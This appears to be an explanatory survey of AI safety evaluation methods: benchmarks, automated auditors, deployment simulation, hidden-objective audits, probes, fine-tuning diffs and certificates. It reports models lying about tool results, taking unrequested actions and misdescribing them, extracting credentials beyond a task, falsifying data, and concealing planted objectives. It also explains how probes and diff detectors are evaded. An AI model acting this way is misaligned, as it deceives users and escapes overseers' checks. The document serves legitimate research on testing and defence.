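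The researchers also replaced every old prompt. For each category, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight candidate prompts in the voices of different invented people, and the larger GPT-5.4 criticised them so that they could be revised. A reviewer can then choose the best five; otherwise, the software keeps the first five. Each prompt also has a version that appeals to authority, and another model translates both versions into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

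Naphade and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,680 of these prompts. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. They also ran the 2024 prompts with the same grader, and compared the English scores:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
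| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average score across the 14 models fell by 0.06, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest drop, at 0.20. Kimi K2 looked safer than Grok 4.3 on the old prompts and less safe on the new ones. Each English score on the new test comes from 670 prompts and has a margin of error of up to about 0.04, so the smallest changes may be noise.

These drops don't show that developers had trained on the old prompts. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 came out, yet its score fell by 0.09. The new prompts must be harder, at least for that model. Models older than a test are therefore useful controls.

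GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions. Naphade and colleagues attribute the scores on the new version entirely to filters that blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores therefore don't measure whether either model would have refused.

It is also odd that the filters blocked everything, because the prompts include requests for advice in regulated fields, which Claude Haiku 4.5 often answered. Filters that strict would probably block many harmless requests too, but the study didn't measure this. A block on the testers' accounts could have produced the same result. Sending some harmless prompts through the same accounts would have helped explain the result.

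The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average across all four languages than in English alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. Since English makes up a quarter of the combined score, Gemini's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

Automation makes frequent updates practical, but GPT-5.4-mini both wrote the English prompts and graded the answers, which carries the same risk as in Golchin and Wetter's experiment. Replacing prompts also makes progress harder to track, because a higher score may only mean the new edition is easier. To correct for this, testers have to run some of the same models on both editions, as Naphade and colleagues did.

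### Keeping prompts secret

Once fresh prompts are published, developers can train on them. MLCommons, a consortium with members from industry, universities and civil society, therefore keeps some of its prompts hidden. Its AILuminate benchmark has over 24,000 test prompts in 12 hazard categories. Developers can use a practice set to find and fix faults, and 1,200 of the practice prompts are public. The hidden set is meant to prevent overfitting, where a system does well only on prompts its developers have seen.

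Hidden prompts also go stale as models change. MLCommons (2026) describes a system of "continuous prompt stewardship", which measures the quality of each prompt to detect stale ones and keeps reserve prompts to replace them. The public results cover English and French, and MLCommons is developing Chinese and Hindi versions.

AILuminate grades a system by comparing its violation count with the counts of several reference models, which are among the safest open models of up to 15 billion parameters. A grade therefore doesn't show how often a system fails, and the same system could get a lower grade if MLCommons switched to safer reference models.

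The standard grades also don't measure resistance to attack. A draft companion benchmark adds jailbreaks, and MLCommons found that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than in the standard test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several of the leading models had standard ratings of "Good" or "Very Good".

A secret test requires readers to trust the organisation that runs it. They can't check the prompts for near-duplicates, loaded wording or missing harms the way Golchin and Wetter did with AdvBench and HarmBench. The organisation could publish prompts after retiring them, which would let outsiders check past results without spoiling the current test.

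The evaluator also has to trust the developer. In an ordinary test of a closed model, every hidden prompt passes through the developer's servers, where the company could record it. Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot of "double-blind" testing in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluator cannot see Gemini's weights and Google cannot see the prompts. The environment belongs to Google's cloud service, so an evaluator who doesn't trust Google has to rely on the cryptographic evidence that it is sealed.

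Secrecy also can't stop a developer from tuning a model to the style of the practice set, which the hidden prompts may share.

### Searching without a fixed list

A red team is a group of people who try to make a model fail in any way they can. They can follow up a suspicious answer, combine several weaknesses and try things that nobody has listed in advance. When they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on their skill, time and access.

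This work is expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes testing by in-house experts and outside organisations, plus over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one chip) of automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. OpenAI also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, fixes them, and tests again.

Open-ended search takes much less human work with automated auditors. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri starts from a seed, a short written instruction that sets up a scenario. One language model, the auditor, acts out the scenario over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of the tested model's tool calls. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Each of two auditor models ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts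 per tested model, and judge models from three companies scored every transcript.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models of the time, while Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. Grok repeatedly took major steps that nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. A test with one question and one graded answer would have missed this pattern.

Models often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that made the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. The reduction was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the rewritten seeds alone. Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet on how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicion.

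The added realism moved opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models missed them. Several models therefore took fewer unrequested actions, which improved their scores, although they may have been just as likely to misbehave when they detected an opportunity.

Anthropic says that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds offer an opportunity to misbehave. Results can also vary greatly with the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to simulate difficult hacking exercises in which GPT-6 Astra could attack outside software projects. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more clearly. Neither percentage is an estimate of what Astra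 would do in ordinary use.

Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures a single behaviour in more depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to estimate how often and how severely it occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. To check the tool, Anthropic instructed some models to misbehave in ten specific ways. According to Rubinlake's summary of the work, also titled *Bloom*, the tool distinguished these models from ordinary ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model showed the behaviour at a similar rate. This is encouraging, although a model that follows an instruction to misbehave is probably easier to catch than one whose training has gone subtly wrong.

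Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this and the short test period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

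Automated search can also miss serious failures, because an auditor tests only the scenarios that its seeds suggest or that it generates itself. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, including Opus 4.7. In 2026, Opus 4.7 was one of the models that broke into real companies' systems, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed nothing that serious.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see its results as independent. The new version includes Bloom and has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and software.

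### How deployment simulation works

Red teams and auditors look for failures in unusual situations, so their results say little about how often ordinary users will encounter them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast those rates at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
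2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

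The method differs from a benchmark most in its fifth step, because anyone with the data can later check whether the forecast was right.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were forms of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine covered dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool, and signs of evaluation awareness.

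The researchers removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it had been in the previous model.

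Failure rates on hard prompts are a poor guide to absolute failure rates in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of hard prompts about hate, but its failure rate in real use was 0.039% of answers. To forecast failures in use from the prompts, the researchers had to estimate from earlier releases how the two rates were related.

The real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

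The extremism cases are still a fair criticism of the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes cannot detect a change. But the simulation's lead on other subjects is small, and a developer cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

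The forecasts of exact rates were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurred 10 times per 100,000 answers would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
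| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common, which is the kind of warning a developer needs. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become less common, but they became more common. For calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Reusing the GPT-5.2 rate would have been much closer. The forecasts were also too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content, which is a worse error in a safety forecast than overstating the risk.

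Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for the previous release's rates.

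The main statistical test, which scored each method by how probable its forecasts made the actual counts, gave a similar result. The simulation did better than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories but not on average ($p=0.66$; values below 0.05 usually count as significant). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, and adds little when the two behave alike.

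The evidence that simulation beats hard prompts at predicting exact rates is also weak. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They later found and corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation look better by comparison. The corrected result narrowly favours the simulation ($p=0.047$), but they warn against treating it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release did not do significantly better than the hard prompts ($p=0.13$).

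All these rates depend on one grader, which marked both the simulated and the real answers. If it misses a type of failure, it will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is about the whole measured rate for several categories.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations in the simulation. If $r(5.4\to5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it answers its own, and $r(5.4)$ the rate in real use, then

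$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the effect of using old conversations, and the second is the effect of an imperfect simulation. The two factors can cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the remaining error, because rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next.

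The GPT-5.6 release shows the method in routine use. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of only 1.2. OpenAI then compared simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5 to cancel out any constant error in the simulation. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a loose statistical threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so either change could be due to chance.

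OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. If that happens often, the fifth step will lose much of its value, since readers can judge a forecaster only by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes.

### Whether models recognise a simulation

Real conversations contain few signs of a test. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether finished conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It did the same for at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of conventional tests, including public coding and mathematics benchmarks.

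The model's written reasoning showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight or grading in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62–76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own users. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and it might detect the change of style. The experiment did not test whether this happens.

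### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model loose on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model invent the results of the agent's tool calls. To make those results realistic, they gave it:

- the record of what had happened in the original conversation
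- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

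OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor found severe misbehaviour in 34 runs, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read messages. Astra did worse than Sol in one respect, as it searched for credentials more often.

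Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI considers this measure less informative than the judge's test, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe cases than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so Astra's stated suspicion does not explain its advantage. But the simulation was less convincing for Astra than the earlier results for GPT-5.2 would suggest.

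### A version for outside testers

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own models. To find out how well an outsider could make the same predictions, Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they compared pairs of models in each category using WildChat, they correctly predicted which would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

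Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good enough to show roughly which failures are common in a model, but not to distinguish two similar models with much confidence. WildChat's users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, so the forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' products. The collection also contains no work by agents.

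### Why simulation cannot replace stress tests

A simulation is unlikely to include events that are rare in real use. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if that sample contained no failures, the zero-failure bound would still allow a rate of about three per million. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit may be adequate when the behaviour is a needless request for confirmation, but not when it is help with a biological weapon.

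Oversampling risky conversations would help. Suppose 1% of conversations touch on weapons and all the catastrophic failures occur in them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations overall then occurs once in 100,000 of these. If 500,000 of a million simulated conversations came from this group, the tester could expect about five failures and then correct the rate for the oversampling. But the tester would need a pool of 50 million conversations to draw from, and would have to know in advance which kinds are risky.

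More data would not account for attackers who adapt, because past conversations contain attacks on the previous model, and an attacker who studies the new one will look for its weaknesses. The simulation also replaces only one answer in each conversation, so it cannot show what happens when a user keeps pressing after a refusal.

New abilities cause a similar problem. If a model can do something its predecessor could not, few users will have asked for it in old conversations, and those who did will have been using a weaker model. The simulation would be least informative about the dangers of a new ability just before release, when nobody has used it yet. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and adversarial tests.

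## Looking inside the model and proving bounds

Sampled answers show only how a model responds to the chosen prompts. White-box methods also examine its weights or internal activations, and could in principle reveal a bad tendency before any prompt brings it out. These methods can also be wrong, and they are hard to check on a real model because nobody knows all of its flaws. Researchers therefore plant a known flaw in a model, which they call a model organism, and test whether auditors can find it.

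### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They invented 52 of these errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. They first trained Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it behaved this way.

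The model also exploited the five errors the researchers had left out. Those five have nothing in common with the other 47 except that reward models supposedly score them all highly. This is good evidence that the model had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After some open-ended work, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had a sample of the training data and succeeded, and their breakthrough was finding the few documents about reward models. The fourth had no training data and failed.

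The fastest team needed one researcher working for 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into thousands of "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and traced one of them to the documents. Anthropic later found that using the same sentence in an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked just as well.

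When the starting point was a strange recipe, the SAE did better than the search, which returned only more recipes. The SAE showed active features about reward model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This experiment is stronger evidence for white-box methods than the game itself, because four teams are too few to separate the effects of tools, data and skill.

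### Repeating the experiment on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it to exploit 46 errors and again left out five. This training also made the model exploit the other five more often, even though it had already been trained on documents about all of them. The result largely answers the objection to the original study that the documents alone might have caused all of these behaviours.

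At first, an automated questioner could get the model to confess. After training in concealment, confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two methods from the original study also failed. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it complete a third-person description of an oddly behaved assistant. On Anthropic's model, they had drawn out information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. The replication took only 100 samples with each method. The failure of the third-person method is a real difference from the original study, but the failure of the user-side method is weak evidence of one, because at a true rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no confession about 30% of the time.

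One SAE feature still became active when the model exploited an error, for example by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote. But the feature also responds to chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature. They did not run a game with auditors, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

### Which tools work when a model hides its flaw

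Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new attempt at the original game, without the training data. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation. Auditors with this tool found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

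The descriptions are sometimes false and may mention details that were not in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The tool can still provide information missing from a model's written reasoning. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%.

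*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted flaws, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted the flaw using documents about it or example conversations. They then trained the model to conceal it, either by imitating evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools, and each attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

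The table shows how much five white-box tools changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the flaw | Concealment training | Change with white-box tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitation | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

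The best tools used only the model's outputs. They had another model write many varied prompts, which raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One of them, which has the model continue raw text, still succeeded 82.6% of the time on the models with document training and strict concealment. But when the flaw came from example conversations and the concealment training was strict, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, or about five extra successes in 224 runs, which could easily be chance.

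White-box tools may be more useful than these results suggest, because the investigator often failed to use good evidence. With one model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also well behind the current frontier, and a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

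### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted flaw can be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in two small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time when the researchers had trained it into the model directly, but only 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

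The quirks were also usually harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's ordinary post-training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. A tool's high score on one set of flawed models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a commercial model.

The planting method can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 models, a simple method of turning activations into words revealed the planted flaw more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A fair test of an auditing tool needs flaws planted in several ways, in models that otherwise work normally.

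### How a linear probe works

Some white-box methods look for one known property instead of searching for any flaw. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads such a property, for instance whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes in four steps:

1. Take prompts with known labels, in this case the 450 safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest.
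2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens. This gives a list $x$ of several thousand numbers.
3. Find a weight for each number, together with an offset $b$, so that the score $w\cdot x+b$ tends to be positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones.
4. Calculate the score for each new prompt and flag it if the score is above a threshold, normally zero.

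Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has only three activations and that training gives $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and $b=-1$. A prompt with activations $(1.5,\,0.5,\,1)$ scores

$$2(1.5)-1(0.5)+0.5(1)-1=2$$

The probe flags this prompt, with an estimated probability of harm of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. A prompt with activations $(0.5,\,1,\,0.4)$ scores −0.8, or 31%, and passes. A third prompt with activations $(1.5,\,3,\,0.4)$ also scores −0.8, because the changes in the first two numbers cancel out. If that combination represented a kind of harm missing from the training examples, the probe could not detect it.

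### What a probe's accuracy implies

A probe's accuracy on test examples is a fair estimate for new examples of the same kind, but can be far too high for others. Tsatsos's probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 (0.5 is chance) on types of XSTest prompt that they had not trained on. The best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.73, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words. On OR-Bench, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts.

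Length can have an even larger effect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks placed among very long passages of code. The probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful passage barely changes the average. A probe that takes the highest score from any ten-token window missed 3.03% of the long attacks.

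Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. They reuse activations that the model computes anyway, which makes them over 10,000 times cheaper than asking a language model to check each request. Kramár and colleagues also tried passing only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a language model. This combination had a lower measured error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. These results make a strong practical case for probes as one layer of defence. But the improved probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the researchers say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

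Rare harms create a further difficulty. The improved probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and caught about 91% of short attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct:

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.914}{0.0001\times0.914+0.9999\times0.007}\approx 0.013$$

Probes for deception are even harder to validate. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on familiar data, but the best reached only 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable examples to test on. A model that lies when told to play a liar may just be following the instruction. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the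 model believes and intends, which is roughly what the probe is meant to reveal. The perfect scores therefore show that the probes can recognise one experimental set-up, but do not give an error rate for a model that deceives on its own initiative.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Auditors who have both the original model and the fine-tuned one can look for what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs both models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averages the difference in their activations over the first five tokens, and translates that difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". An AI investigator given these results identified the broad topic of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could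 only chat with the models.

The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as a commercial developer might. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with diluted training. It compares the scores the two models give to every possible next token and lists the tokens whose scores rise most often. This requires the models' output scores but not their weights. On models with planted biases, the lists contained words related to about a third of the biases. Such a list could help a developer guess which cues might bring out conditional misalignment.

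Someone who wants to hide a change can defeat any one of these comparisons. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger. When they also trained the model to behave like the original on ordinary text, comparisons of activations and outputs became much less effective. Their best method, which compares the weights, still ranked a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Rearranging the model's internal units then defeated the weight comparison but not the others, so auditors should combine methods.

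Even that result isn't a working detector, because the researchers needed to know the trigger word in advance to score the lists. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls, so it had found something the model had learned to recognise, which was not necessarily a backdoor.

### Further training as a test

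Fine-tuning may remove a bad behaviour or only suppress it, and the model's answers can look the same either way. An auditor with access to the weights can train the model a little more and see how easily the behaviour returns. Since almost any model can learn bad behaviour from enough examples, the auditor needs to compare the result with that of a control model that never had the behaviour.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop inserting security flaws into code. An auditor fine-tunes this model and a control on the same 20 examples of flawed code, then gives both models other programming tasks. If the repaired model inserts flaws in 60% of the tasks and the control in 5% (invented figures), the repair probably left much of the old behaviour in place. If both insert flaws in 5%, the result is reassuring, but fine-tuning on other examples might still have revived the behaviour.

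Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied models that had apparently lost hazardous knowledge through a leading unlearning method. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought most of it back, so the method had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The test also directly measures a risk of releasing a model's weights.

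Further safety training is a less reliable check. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors that survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts that drew out the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on everything else. If a model behaves well after such training, the auditor may simply not have found the trigger.

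### What a certificate proves

None of these methods can rule out a failure on an input that nobody has tried. A formal certificate can, within limits. It is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set:

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x),\; P\big(f(x')\big) \text{ is true}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $S(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to it, $f$ is the system and $P$ is the property.

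A simple example is the method that Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, as GCG does. The system checks the prompt with a safety filter, then removes the last token and checks again, until it has removed 20. It refuses if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

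To prove this, note that if the attacker adds $k$ tokens, with $k$ no greater than 20, the version with $k$ tokens removed is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system must refuse, whatever the extra tokens are. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 21 checks cover more than $10^{100}$ possible endings, which sampling could not do. If the filter flags 95 of 100 unmodified harmful requests, the system will refuse at least those 95 under every attack of this type.

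The extra checks also make false alarms more likely. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts could flag up to 19% of harmless prompts if its 21 decisions were independent, though the real figure is probably lower because the versions overlap. The number of checks also grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. Covering every way to remove up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks.

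The certificate doesn't cover attacks that reword the request. Karne's guard models missed many indirect requests even without added tokens, and the proof doesn't apply to those requests.

Proving that a system never gives a harmful answer would require a definition of harm that a computer could apply to every possible answer. But harm depends on facts outside the text, such as why someone wants a message-posting bot, or whether the server that a model attacks is real. The certificate above avoids this problem by proving only that the system refuses what the filter flags, so all the filter's mistakes carry over.

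Supporters of formal methods reasonably reply that many useful safety properties are easier to define. A bank can require that no payment leaves an account without a valid approval code, and enforce this in ordinary software that the model cannot change. Engineers can then prove that the rule holds whatever the model writes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to wider harms, using a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Such a proof would guarantee safety only if its assumptions were true. In Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, everyone assumed that the models had no internet access, and a flawless proof based on that assumption would not have prevented the intrusions.

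| Method | Access needed | Failure it can catch | Known blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-objective audit | Chat at least; weights and training data help greatly | A common cause behind many odd behaviours | Flaws that the model has learned to conceal well |
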